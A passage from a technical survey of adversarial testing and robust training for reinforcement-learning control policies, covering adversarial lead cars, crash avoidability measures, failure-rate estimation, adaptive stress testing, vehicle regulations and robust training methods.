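With such limits, a following car that keeps its distance and brakes when it should will not hit the adversary. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres apart, and the adversary brakes as hard as it can to 17 metres per second, its lowest speed in one of the tests. On the most slippery simulated road, the following car can brake at only about 3.9 metres per second squared. Even if it starts braking a full second late, the gap shrinks by about 21 metres, to 39.

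The team tested two car-following policies from its earlier work, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Both had learned behind a lead car driving at 17 to 30 metres per second. The table gives the average number of collisions per adversary training run of 2,500 drives, each up to five minutes long.

| Adversary's speed range (metres per second) | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
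|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

Over all runs, the imitation policy crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learned policy crashed 16 times. Neither had crashed in earlier tests with 10 hours of ordinary and emergency manoeuvres. The imitation policy had looked safer in those tests because it stayed at least 23.8 metres behind the car in front, while the reinforcement-learned policy came within 7.8 metres.

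The crashes showed that the imitation policy kept accelerating whenever the gap was longer than two seconds, even if the car in front was braking. For example, at 30 metres per second, a gap of 70 metres is 2.3 seconds, so the policy speeds up. If the car in front has slowed to 17 metres per second, the gap will close in just over five seconds. The adversaries learned to open a gap, wait until the car behind was accelerating hard, and then brake.

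Depending on the speed range, an adversary needed an average of 245 to 1,031 drives, or about 20 to 86 hours of driving, to cause its first crash with the imitation policy. Ten hours of adversarial training would usually have found no crashes either. Its advantage over ordinary testing came later, when the adversary had learned how to cause crashes and did so in large numbers.

The reinforcement-learned policy may also have more weaknesses than the 16 crashes revealed. All 16 happened when the adversary could drive faster than any lead car in the policy's training. In the 17–35 range, the first crash came after an average of 2,451 of the 2,500 drives, so a longer attack might have found many more.

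An adversary's behavior depends heavily on its reward. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained an adversary in a small highway simulation. It received 1 point if only the victim crashed, 0.5 if both crashed, and −1 if only the adversary crashed. They wanted the adversary to drive properly, but half a point for a shared crash still makes ramming the victim better than leaving it alone. They report that the victim's reward fell, but they don't report how often it crashed or who was at fault.

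*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) trained one adversary to make learned drivers collide and another to make them leave the road. The second learned faster. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attack with a neutral agent, one that is not the victim's direct opponent, as is the case for most other drivers on a real road. They report effective attacks in several settings, including a highway simulator.

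### Which crashes were avoidable

A crash can be entirely another driver's fault and still be avoidable. If a reckless driver cuts in, for example, a good driver might still brake in time. Avoidability matters more than blame for judging a policy, and researchers have tried several ways to measure it.

One way to rule out unavoidable crashes is to limit the adversary in advance, as Kuutti's team did. *ARC* (2021) uses the same limits on acceleration and treats every collision within them as a mistake by the car under test. This method is easy to apply to two cars in one lane, but at a junction with many road users, it would be much harder to find limits that exclude every unavoidable crash without also excluding realistic bad driving.

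Another way is to examine each crash afterwards. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks at the last two seconds before impact. It counts the crash as avoidable if, at any of the moments it samples, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

Here $v$ is the speed in metres per second, 6.5 is the assumed deceleration in metres per second squared, and 1.5 metres is a safety margin. At 15 metres per second, the stopping distance is 18.8 metres. A car that hits a stationary lorry at this speed was 30 metres away two seconds earlier, so the crash counts as avoidable.

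The measure can also count a crash as avoidable when no real controller could have prevented it. Suppose the road is clear until a lorry pulls out 10 metres ahead, with no room to swerve. Even with full braking, the car hits it within a second, but the crash counts as avoidable because the road was clear earlier in the two-second window. The formula also leaves out reaction time, and at this speed the car travels 7.5 metres in half a second. The paper treats the measure as only weak evidence that a crash exposes a correctable weakness.

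Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, use a broader definition, under which a situation is solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely. Since nobody can try every policy, they use a rule-based expert driver that knows exactly how the other vehicles will move. If the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of its route, the situation counts as solvable.

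This test can misjudge whether a crash was avoidable. The expert may escape only because it has advance information that a real car would lack, or it may crash where a better driver would have escaped. Its advantage over the stopping-distance formula is that it tests a whole manoeuvre instead of single moments. Mei's team also points out that the other driver can behave realistically and still leave the car under test with no way to escape.

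Most crashes that such searches produce may still be useful. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) altered driving scenes to make accidents more likely and found that an ideal car could have avoided more than 90% of them by acting about two seconds before impact. That percentage depends on how the accidents are generated, and it could be much lower if an adversary were free to ram its victim.

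### Human opponents

People can learn about an opponent in far fewer attempts than a neural network needs, but they also get far fewer attempts. Of 100 volunteers who used joysticks to try to topple a simulated walking robot, only three succeeded. People have a better chance against a table tennis robot, because they see how it handles another shot in every rally.

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a robot arm that played 29 matches against people it had not played before. It won 13, including all those against beginners and 55% of those against intermediate players, but lost every match against the most advanced players. Its main weakness was underspin, the backward rotation that makes a ball stay low after it bounces. The robot had difficulty judging spin during play, and reaching for a low ball brought its bat close to the table. It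 could adapt by tracking how an opponent played and choosing among its learned strokes to suit, but this does not help much if none of the strokes deals well with a particular ball.

Sony's robot Ace, which the company presented in *Nature* in April 2026, plays at a much higher level. It won three of five matches against elite players, and Sony later tested it against professionals. Such matches show how well a robot plays against people using skills that work against other people, but they are weaker evidence of how exploitable it is. A player gets perhaps a hundred points in a match to find a weakness, while Gleave's adversaries had 20 million time steps. Match results alone also don't show whether players improved as they got to know the robot. Testing that would require comparing early points with late ones.

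In Go, the most effective human attack on KataGo came from a person who studied a weakness that a trained adversary had found. Enthusiasts and professionals had already used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. Someone with a copy of a table-tennis robot's policy and a good simulator could try the same approach by training an adversary to find a shot the robot misses and then learning to play it.

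## Searching for failures before deployment

An adversary that beats a policy proves that the policy has a weakness. Before deploying the policy on the road, a company also needs to know how often it would fail there. Ordinary testing estimates this rate poorly when failures are rare, because even a long test may not contain one.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $P$ of drives, independently from one drive to the next. The chance of $n$ drives in a row without a failure is then $(1-P)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out any value of $P$ that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

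$$(1-P)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 drives without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 0.3%, so the policy could still crash up to three times in every thousand drives. By the same formula, if a policy fails once in 100,000 drives, engineers need about 300,000 drives for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a self-driving car company that decides a single crash caused by its car outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that its car causes less than one crash per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive it 300 million miles without causing one. If the company then changed the policy's weights, it would strictly speaking have to start the count again, because the policy would be new.

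The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. A thousand drives on dry roads give no bound for icy roads, and repeating a simulation that always plays out the same way adds no evidence. The bound also doesn't cover disturbances that someone chooses, which is why random push tests could miss the weakness of the walking robot ANYmal.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato's team at DeepMind trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, starting from random poses. The trained policy fell about once in 110,000 trials. A test of 300,000 trials, more than the policy needed for training, would still have had about a 7% chance of showing no falls.

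The team's search method relies on earlier versions of a policy, which fail more often than the finished one and often for the same reasons. During training, engineers record each trial's starting pose, the stage of training, and whether the robot fell. They then train a second network to use the pose and the stage to predict the risk of a fall. To search for failures of the finished policy, they draw many random starting poses, rate them with the network, and run only the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeat this with new poses until the robot falls. Rating a pose takes far less computing than simulating the robot, so the engineers can rate many poses for each one they simulate.

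A version of the policy that falls once in 100 trials produces 100 falls in about 10,000 trials, while the finished policy would need 11 million trials to produce as many. The network's predicted risks may be much too high for the finished policy, but this doesn't matter for the search, because the same pose would still rank as the riskiest if every risk were overestimated tenfold.

The team also tested driving policies in a racing simulator with randomly generated tracks, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The table shows how many trials each method needed, on average, to find a failure of the median policy of the five.

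| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Repeating the starts that caused failures in training | – | 10,000 |
| Starts that the predictor rates as riskiest | 5 | 33 |

The median speed-up over random trials was 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. Total time fell by a smaller factor because the predictor also had to be trained. For the humanoid, it fell from 77 hours of simulation to 76 minutes, 70 of which were spent training the predictor.

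Retesting situations that caused failures in training is simpler but less reliable. One of the five humanoid policies no longer fell from any of the poses that had caused falls in training, but it still fell from others. The predictor has a similar limit, because it has no examples of failures unique to the finished policy. Tests of smaller networks would also have missed the cars that stopped on the highway ramp.

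### Finding the most likely path to a crash

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure, because a search for any failure can return a crash that would almost never happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. In simulated encounters, researchers found several kinds of near mid-air collision and reported them to the developers. The results contributed to the system's certification.

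*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the method as a loop. A search algorithm chooses the next action in the car's surroundings, such as how a pedestrian moves and how much error a sensor reading contains. The simulator carries out this action, lets the car react, and returns the action's probability and whether a failure has occurred. The algorithm learns from these results and tries again. It doesn't need access to the internals of the simulator or the car's software.

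The search algorithm is often a reinforcement learner with its own reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard version, which has this form:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a failure occurs} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the chosen action, and $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure, such as the closest distance between car and pedestrian. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in a crash, the most likely one has the highest return.

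Suppose there are two ways to make a car hit a pedestrian. In the first, the pedestrian suddenly sprints into the road, which has a probability of one in a million. In the second, the pedestrian hesitates (1 in 10) and the car misjudges their position at two moments in a row (1 in 20 each time), which has a combined probability of 1 in 4,000. If we ignore all the other steps, the returns are −13.8 for the sprint and −8.3 for the hesitation, so the search favours the hesitation.

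The term $-d$ is reward shaping, which guides the search towards near misses before it has found a crash. If the distance penalty is too small, the search learns to avoid crashes. For example, if each metre of distance subtracts one point, a near miss at 2 metres scores −2, which is better than either crash. Engineers can prevent this reward hacking by multiplying the distance by a large constant.

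*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft to cars. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by Monte Carlo tree search, and it found them more efficiently. Monte Carlo tree search is an algorithm that explores promising branches of a tree of possible events. According to the paper, the events to search for need a tighter definition. If every contact counts as a failure, for example, the search could return a case where a pedestrian walks into a stationary car.

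The probability of the likeliest path is not the car's crash rate, because thousands of less likely paths may also end in a crash.

### Turning a biased test into a failure rate

A test that concentrates on dangerous situations produces far more failures than normal use would. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure less weight the more the test exaggerated its situation:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$$

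$\hat{P}$ is the estimated failure rate in normal use. The situation in trial $i$ is $x_i$, which has probability $p(x_i)$ in normal use and $q(x_i)$ in the test. $C_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one drive in 1,000 takes place on ice, and the lane-keeping car crashes in 2% of icy drives and never on dry roads. Its true crash rate is 2 in 100,000. Engineers who don't know that rate simulate 1,000 drives, half of them on ice, and see about 10 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.002/1,000, which equals the true rate of 2 in 100,000. Random testing would have needed about 500,000 drives to produce as many crashes.

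The estimate is right on average if every situation in which the policy can fail has some chance of appearing in the test. But if that chance is small, a single test can be badly wrong. Suppose the car also crashes in one dry drive in 10,000, when the sun is low, so its true crash rate is about 12 in 100,000. The test contains only 500 dry drives, and in 95% of such tests none of them ends in a crash. The engineers again get an estimate of about 2 in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. In the other 5% of tests, a single crash on a dry road has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to roughly 200 in 100,000, about 17 times the true rate.

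The estimate also depends on knowing how common each situation is. If engineers assume that one drive in 1,000 takes place on ice when the true figure is one in 100, crashes on ice will be ten times as frequent as they think, and more simulation will not reveal the mistake. For many attacks, nobody knows these probabilities. There is no record of how often an opponent lies down in front of a humanoid robot, so an adversary's wins with this tactic show how exploitable the runner is, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

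Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to decide which situations to test more often. They drew starting poses at random and kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, so a pose with a 1% risk had a 10% chance of being tested. If the predictions are accurate, the square root gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate when the same pose sometimes leads to a fall and sometimes doesn't.

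This method needed 15,000 trials for the humanoid instead of 510,000, and 750 for driving instead of 11,000, to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate in 95% of attempts. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

If the predictor underrates a dangerous pose, the estimate will usually be too low, as in the example with the low sun. Uesato's team suggests running an ordinary random test alongside the biased one and using the random test's result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

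Better estimates also help engineers choose between policies. When the team compared 50 versions of the humanoid's policy, 36 had never failed by the end of ordinary testing, so they could not be ranked. Using the predictor, the team soon identified the weak ones and chose a policy that was more than three times as reliable.

### Training traffic to be dangerous

Unlike a starting pose, which is a single choice, a drive involves many choices by many road users, most of which don't affect safety. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated background traffic to create dangerous encounters. The simulated vehicles usually behave like those in recordings of real traffic, but at selected moments a network makes one of them more likely to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

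Feng's team first trained a network simply to cause crashes. It controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test and received 20 points for each crash. Ordinary PPO made no progress because 99.3% of the steps in its data involved no danger. After the team removed these steps and joined the remaining ones together, the network learned to cause more crashes. In one crash, three vehicles together boxed the car in.

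The team used a different reward to measure the crash rate, because causing as many crashes as possible is not the best way to measure it. The reward is zero for a drive without a crash and negative for a drive with one. The penalty is larger if the test makes that crash too rare compared with real traffic, so the network increases its return by making the test include more of the crashes that matter most for the real rate. The choice of training data also mattered. When the network learned from data it had collected itself, it caused more and more crashes but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate, which shows that a rising number of crashes does not prove a test is improving.

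In 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of tests with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times the rate of 0.000016% with natural traffic. After weighting, both tests gave the same crash rate within their margins of error. Estimating this rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 tests with the trained traffic and 190 million with natural traffic, about 2,100 times as many.

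The saving is smaller than the increase in crashes because crashes with very unequal weights provide less information. Reaching this precision takes about 30 crashes with natural traffic, but took about 290 with the trained traffic. For 25-kilometre drives on a three-lane highway, the saving was a factor of 940.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on empty test tracks with computer-generated traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, whereas natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. The tests used the car's real brakes and steering, but its sensors had no physical vehicles to detect. The method varied only the traffic and the roads. Adding weather would require data on how often each kind occurs.

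More recent searches, such as Teach-to-Crash for cars and the adversaries trained against walking robots, are mostly meant to find failures that engineers can repair. They don't give a failure rate for ordinary use unless someone also knows how likely each disturbance is.

### When a search finds a failure, and when it doesn't

One failure proves that a policy can fail in the simulator, but whether it matters in practice depends on how realistic the search was. Uesato's method tests only situations that can occur in normal use, and Feng's gives unlikely encounters a low weight. Many adversaries instead work within fixed limits, such as a maximum sensor error of 3 degrees. Even if each error is realistic, the whole sequence may not be. If a fall requires 20 independent errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, it will almost never happen by chance. But real errors are often not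 independent, so engineers need recordings that show how errors change over time as well as how large they get.

The failure may also exist only in the simulator. An adversary can exploit errors in the simulated physics, as a policy can during training, for instance by making the robot stumble over a contact force that no real floor could produce. Engineers can check this by replaying the failure in a different simulator or, where it is safe, on the physical machine, as Shi's team did with ANYmal.

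If a failure found in simulation does not recur on the real machine, a few attempts are not enough to dismiss it. After ten replays without a fall, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a fall per replay is still 26%. A real failure that the simulator cannot produce is even harder to notice. For example, if every simulated floor is hard, no search in that simulator will find a fall on soft ground.

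When a search finds no failures, the bound of $3/n$ does not apply, because an adversary's attempts are not a random sample of normal use. A thousand attempts may all be variations of one attack, such as pushes from the same side.

Engineers can learn more from a search that finds no failures if they first try the same method on a policy with a known weakness, such as an earlier version. Finding nothing in the new policy means little if the method also misses the known weakness. If the method finds that weakness quickly, the new policy probably doesn't share it, though it may have others.

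### What safety rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must show that their system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Very safe driving elsewhere therefore can't make up for frequent crashes at junctions. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but the regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation.

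Proving this from operation alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. Under the EU's small-series scheme, owners can register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Running ten hours a day, 1,500 vehicles would need five and a half years to reach that total, so approval before release has to rest on other evidence.

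Simulation can provide some of it, particularly for situations that are hard to stage on a track or a public road. The 2022 regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the simulator's results agree with physical tests, and it does not let simulation replace the physical tests it prescribes. The manufacturer must also explain how it selected its scenarios, and the approval authority checks whether they cover enough. A search for failures could support this explanation, especially if the manufacturer reports which conditions the search left out.

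The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring vehicles after release. They may use virtual tests if they have validated the simulator. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

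The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A proposed clarification, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers choose how to demonstrate this and does not presume that any one approach is better. Countries also have some freedom. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency about one of the two UN texts, explains that a signatory that cannot adopt the rules at home must give the reason in writing.

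The EU's 2026 rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h, specify tests in more detail. The car must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel. Testers place an object at prescribed points on the car's path, such as behind a curve on a ramp. The object is the size of the smallest road user that the system can detect. Because the list of points is public, a developer can train a policy on exactly these positions, which makes a pass weaker evidence of how the car performs at others. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can demand additional conditions, from which it will learn more if the developer does not know them in advance.

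## Training a controller to withstand attack

Engineers who find a weakness can retrain the policy on it. Retraining worked for the walking robot ANYmal, but the humanoid runner that Gleave's team retrained still lost to new adversaries. Engineers can also train the policy and its adversary together, so that the policy faces new attacks as it improves.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training maximises the average return. Robust training maximises the return against the most harmful adversary:

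$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\; J(\pi,\nu)$$

$J(\pi,\nu)$ is the expected return when the policy $\pi$ acts against the adversary $\nu$. The inner minimum is a policy's return against its most damaging adversary, and the outer maximum is taken over policies to make that return as high as possible. The adversary needs a limit, such as a maximum force, or it could always win. Domain randomization instead averages over random conditions, so a rare but disastrous condition has little effect on the average.

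Nobody can try every adversary against every policy, so in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) approximated the objective by alternating between two phases until training ended. They trained the policy for some rounds against a fixed adversary, then froze the policy and trained the adversary, whose reward was the negative of the policy's. The adversary applied forces to chosen points on simulated robots, such as the feet. Because many simulator errors act like extra forces, Pinto's team expected a policy that withstands the adversary to cope with an inaccurate simulator too.

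The team trained 50 policies for each of several tasks, froze them, and trained a new adversary against them. The policies from alternating training withstood the adversary better than ordinarily trained ones and also performed better when mass and friction changed. Without disturbances, the best two-legged walker from alternating training scored 5,854 points, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinarily trained one, and the largest drop in score on any task was about 1%.

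### Chasing the last attack

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) describe a case where training against a single adversary goes wrong. A robot walks east while the adversary sends wind from the north or the south. To put numbers on this, let $w$ be 1 for north wind and −1 for south wind, let $u$ be how far the robot leans north, and let the robot lose $(u-w)^2$ points at each step.

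If the wind always comes from the north, the policy learns to lean north ($u=1$) and loses nothing. The adversary then switches to south wind, and the robot loses 4 points per step. The policy learns to lean south, the adversary switches back, and the cycle repeats. A robot that stays upright loses only 1 point per step in either wind, so $u=0$ is the max-min solution, but full alternation between the policy and the adversary never settles there. Whenever training stops, the robot is leaning one way. In calm air, a leaning robot loses 1 point per step and an upright one loses nothing, so the training has also made the robot worse at ordinary walking.

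Vinitsky's team tested this by swapping adversaries between training runs. Policies trained against a single adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, even though all the adversaries had the same limits. A high return at the end of training therefore did not show that a policy could withstand other adversaries.

To fix this, the team trains several adversaries and picks one at random for each episode. In the wind example, if all of them blow from the north and the robot leans north, any one of them can do better by blowing from the south instead. Once both directions are equally common, the robot does best by staying upright. Policies trained against three adversaries still performed well under the swaps. The table shows their average rewards on three simulated robots whose body parts had combinations of friction not seen in training.

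| Training | One-legged hopper | Two-legged runner | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

One adversary helped here, but on a second set of tests, with other values of mass and friction, it slightly lowered the hopper's reward. More adversaries are not always better. Total training was the same in every row, so each adversary in a larger group trained less. Domain randomization did best on two robots and worst on the third, where the policy had specialised in low friction. The swap test is milder than the one Pinto's team used, because an adversary from another run never trained against the policy it attacks.

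An adversary that is too strong can teach a policy to avoid the task. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal, loses 20 for falling and gets nothing for standing still. If the adversary can topple the robot in more than a third of its attempts to reach the goal, standing still scores higher on average than walking. The policy learns to stay put, even if it could have earned 10 points every time without the adversary. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can make the task impossible.

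### Similar actions for similar observations

Sensor attacks allow a more direct defence. If an error of a few centimetres in the measured lane position barely changes the steering, an attacker who can cause only such errors has little to work with. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* developed this idea in 2020. In its *state-adversarial* formulation, the true state $s$ stays as it is, but the adversary can replace the observation with any $\hat{s}$ from a set $B(s)$ of nearby ones. Training maximises the return minus a penalty:

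$$J(\pi) - \kappa \sum_{s} \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D\big(\pi(s),\,\pi(\hat{s})\big)$$

$D$ measures how much the policy's action changes, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. For each state met in training, the method searches for the observation that would change the action most and adjusts the policy's parameters to shrink that change.

If the lane-keeping car steers 10 degrees for each metre of error, a false reading of 10 centimetres turns the wheel by one degree. Halving the response to 5 degrees per metre halves the attacker's influence, but the car also corrects real errors more weakly. With a very large $\kappa$, the safest response is to ignore the sensors.

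In tests on a simulated humanoid, an ordinary PPO policy earned 5,271 points undisturbed and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. A policy trained with the penalty earned 6,624 and 6,074. One that was simply attacked during half of its training steps earned only 234, even undisturbed.

Similar actions are not always enough. Suppose a car can arrive at either of two forks. The safe exit is on the left at fork A and on the right at fork B, and an attacker can make each fork look like the other. A car that relies on its camera can then be made to take the wrong exit every time. One that always turns left is safe at A but wrong at B, and one that picks an exit at random, with equal odds, is right half the time at both. If a policy without memory has a worst-case success rate above 50% at A, its rate at B must be below 50%, so no such policy is best at both. The 2020 paper uses a different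 counterexample to prove that, under the strongest adversary, a memoryless policy that is best in every state does not always exist.

A car that remembers which road it took could tell the forks apart. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* therefore combined a policy with memory, training that alternates between the policy and an adversary that falsifies its observations, and the penalty on changed actions. It then tested the policies against six kinds of attack, including hundreds of separately trained adversaries. Each pair of numbers gives the average reward without an attack and under the worst attack.

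| Training | Four-legged walker | Two-legged runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Penalty on changed actions | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Memory and learned adversary | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| All three measures | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The penalty alone halved the runner's normal reward. It also appeared to protect better before it was tested against a learned adversary. On the walker, the strongest earlier attack left the policy with 3,412 points, while the learned adversary left it with 2,511. Combining all three gave the best worst-case result on both robots but reduced normal reward by 6% on one and 13% on the other.

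### Attacks at vulnerable moments

If an adversary attacks at every step of training, the policy comes to expect constant interference and moves too cautiously everywhere. Zhang and colleagues, whose humanoid climbed stairs and slopes much more reliably after adversarial training, avoided this by letting the adversary choose when to strike. At each step $t$, it decides whether to attack ($b_t=1$) or not ($b_t=0$), and it maximises

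$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat{r}_t\right] - \lambda \sum_t b_t$$

Training alternates between an adversary and a policy that can already walk. The adversary can alter the robot's sensor readings, height map, joint commands and motor strength. Its reward $\hat{r}_t$ increases when the robot falls, tilts, or has fast body rotation or vertical movement. Each attack subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward.

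The penalty for each attack, $\lambda$, needs tuning. Zhang's team tried values from 0.001 to 10 for a policy that imitates whole-body movements, and performance peaked at about 0.1. Smaller penalties let the adversary attack at too many harmless moments, while larger ones made it attack so rarely that the policy learned little from it.

Training with attacks of the strength used in the main tests did not worsen normal walking. In simulation without disturbances, the policy trained this way missed its commanded speed by an average of 0.195 metres per second, compared with 0.206 for a policy trained with domain randomization. When the team trained with stronger attacks, undisturbed performance fell, but more slowly with selective attacks than with constant ones. On the physical robot, the policy for whole-body movement completed a 48-second dance, while the one trained with domain randomization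 lost its balance after 26 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against the finished walking policy, so its 95.7% success rate under attack may apply only to the kind of attack it was trained against. The trials on real stairs, gravel and sand are better evidence, because nobody had tuned those disturbances to either policy, but they show robustness to rough ground rather than to an attacker.

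### Two defences for a left turn

The research group that attacked left-turning cars in the SUMO simulator also developed two driving defences. As in the group's 2024 attack, the adversary earns a point only for a collision.

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an adversary falsifies the car's observations at every step while the driving policy trains under two constraints. The first keeps the policy's actions under false observations close to those it would take under true ones. The second requires the adversary's estimate of crash probability to be low for the actions the policy chooses when it is not under attack. This is meant to stop the policy from adapting so much to false observations that it drives badly with true ones.

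*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) limits the adversary to five strikes in a drive of up to 30 steps. So few strikes produce little training data, and random sampling would mostly draw from the thousands of normal steps. The method therefore stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws half of each training batch from the attacked ones. It requires similar actions only for the attacked steps.

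The table shows the percentage of left turns completed without a collision and the average speed when there is no attack, in metres per second. The attacks could change each of the policy's inputs by up to 0.05. DARRL is an older defence whose adversary plans only one step ahead.

| Test and policy | Success, no attack | Speed, no attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, PPO | 100 | 13.05 | 1.0 |
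| Fan, DARRL | 98.5 | 12.78 | 68.2 |
| Fan, new method | 100 | 12.57 | 87.2 |
| Wei, PPO | 100 | 12.97 | 12.7 |
| Wei, DARRL | 81.7 | 12.73 | 42.2 |
| Wei, new method | 100 | 10.98 | 95.6 |

The two halves of the table are not directly comparable, because the adversary in the first half could attack throughout the drive. Wei's team did not compare its method with Fan's. On nominally the same task, DARRL completed 98.5% of undisturbed turns in one paper and 81.7% in the other, so part of each new method's lead over DARRL may depend on how well DARRL happened to train.

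Normal driving became about 4% slower with Fan's method and 15% slower with Wei's. Wei and colleagues consider the loss of speed justified by more careful driving, but their policy also shows signs of being overly cautious. When the adversary attacked at every step, the policy had fewer collisions than a version trained against constant attacks but also completed slightly fewer turns, so more of its drives must have ended with the car neither crashing nor arriving.

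Neither paper reports training a new adversary from scratch against the finished policy, and one of Fan's results suggests that such a test could matter. Success under attack was 74.5% when inputs could change by up to 0.03, but 87.2% when they could change by up to 0.05. The larger limit allows every attack that the smaller one does, so success should not rise. Unless the two figures come from differently trained policies, the adversary with the larger limit missed some effective attacks, and the true worst-case success rate at 0.05 is 74.5% or lower. Fan's training lasted at most 90,000 simulated steps, so training more adversaries from scratch would have taken little computation.

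Fan and colleagues also found that a policy can resist small input changes and still be easy to defeat. Of the policies trained with older methods, the one trained with the TD3 algorithm changed its actions least when they nudged its inputs, but it completed only 5.3% of turns under the strongest attack.

### What a certificate proves

All these results come from testing particular attacks, and a better attacker might do more damage. A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given limit can do more than a stated amount of harm.

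The simplest guarantee limits how much an attack can change a single action. If a policy's steering command is $2x_1 - x_2$ and each input can be wrong by up to 0.1, the command can change by at most $0.1 \times (2+1) = 0.3$. For a neural network, a program can calculate the possible range of every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. But these ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose two units always produce the same number, between 1 and 1.2, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but a program that treats the units separately gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. *Convex relaxation* tracks some of the relationships between units and gives narrower ranges, though in a large network they can still be much wider than the true ones.

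*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* applied such certificates to policies for four Atari games, with each pixel allowed to change by one brightness level out of 256. The method could not certify any action of the ordinary policies. It also certified no actions for one policy trained to keep its actions stable, although that policy kept a perfect score in Pong under attack. A policy without certificates is therefore not necessarily weak. To get certificates, training has to use convex relaxation, which favours networks with narrow calculated ranges.

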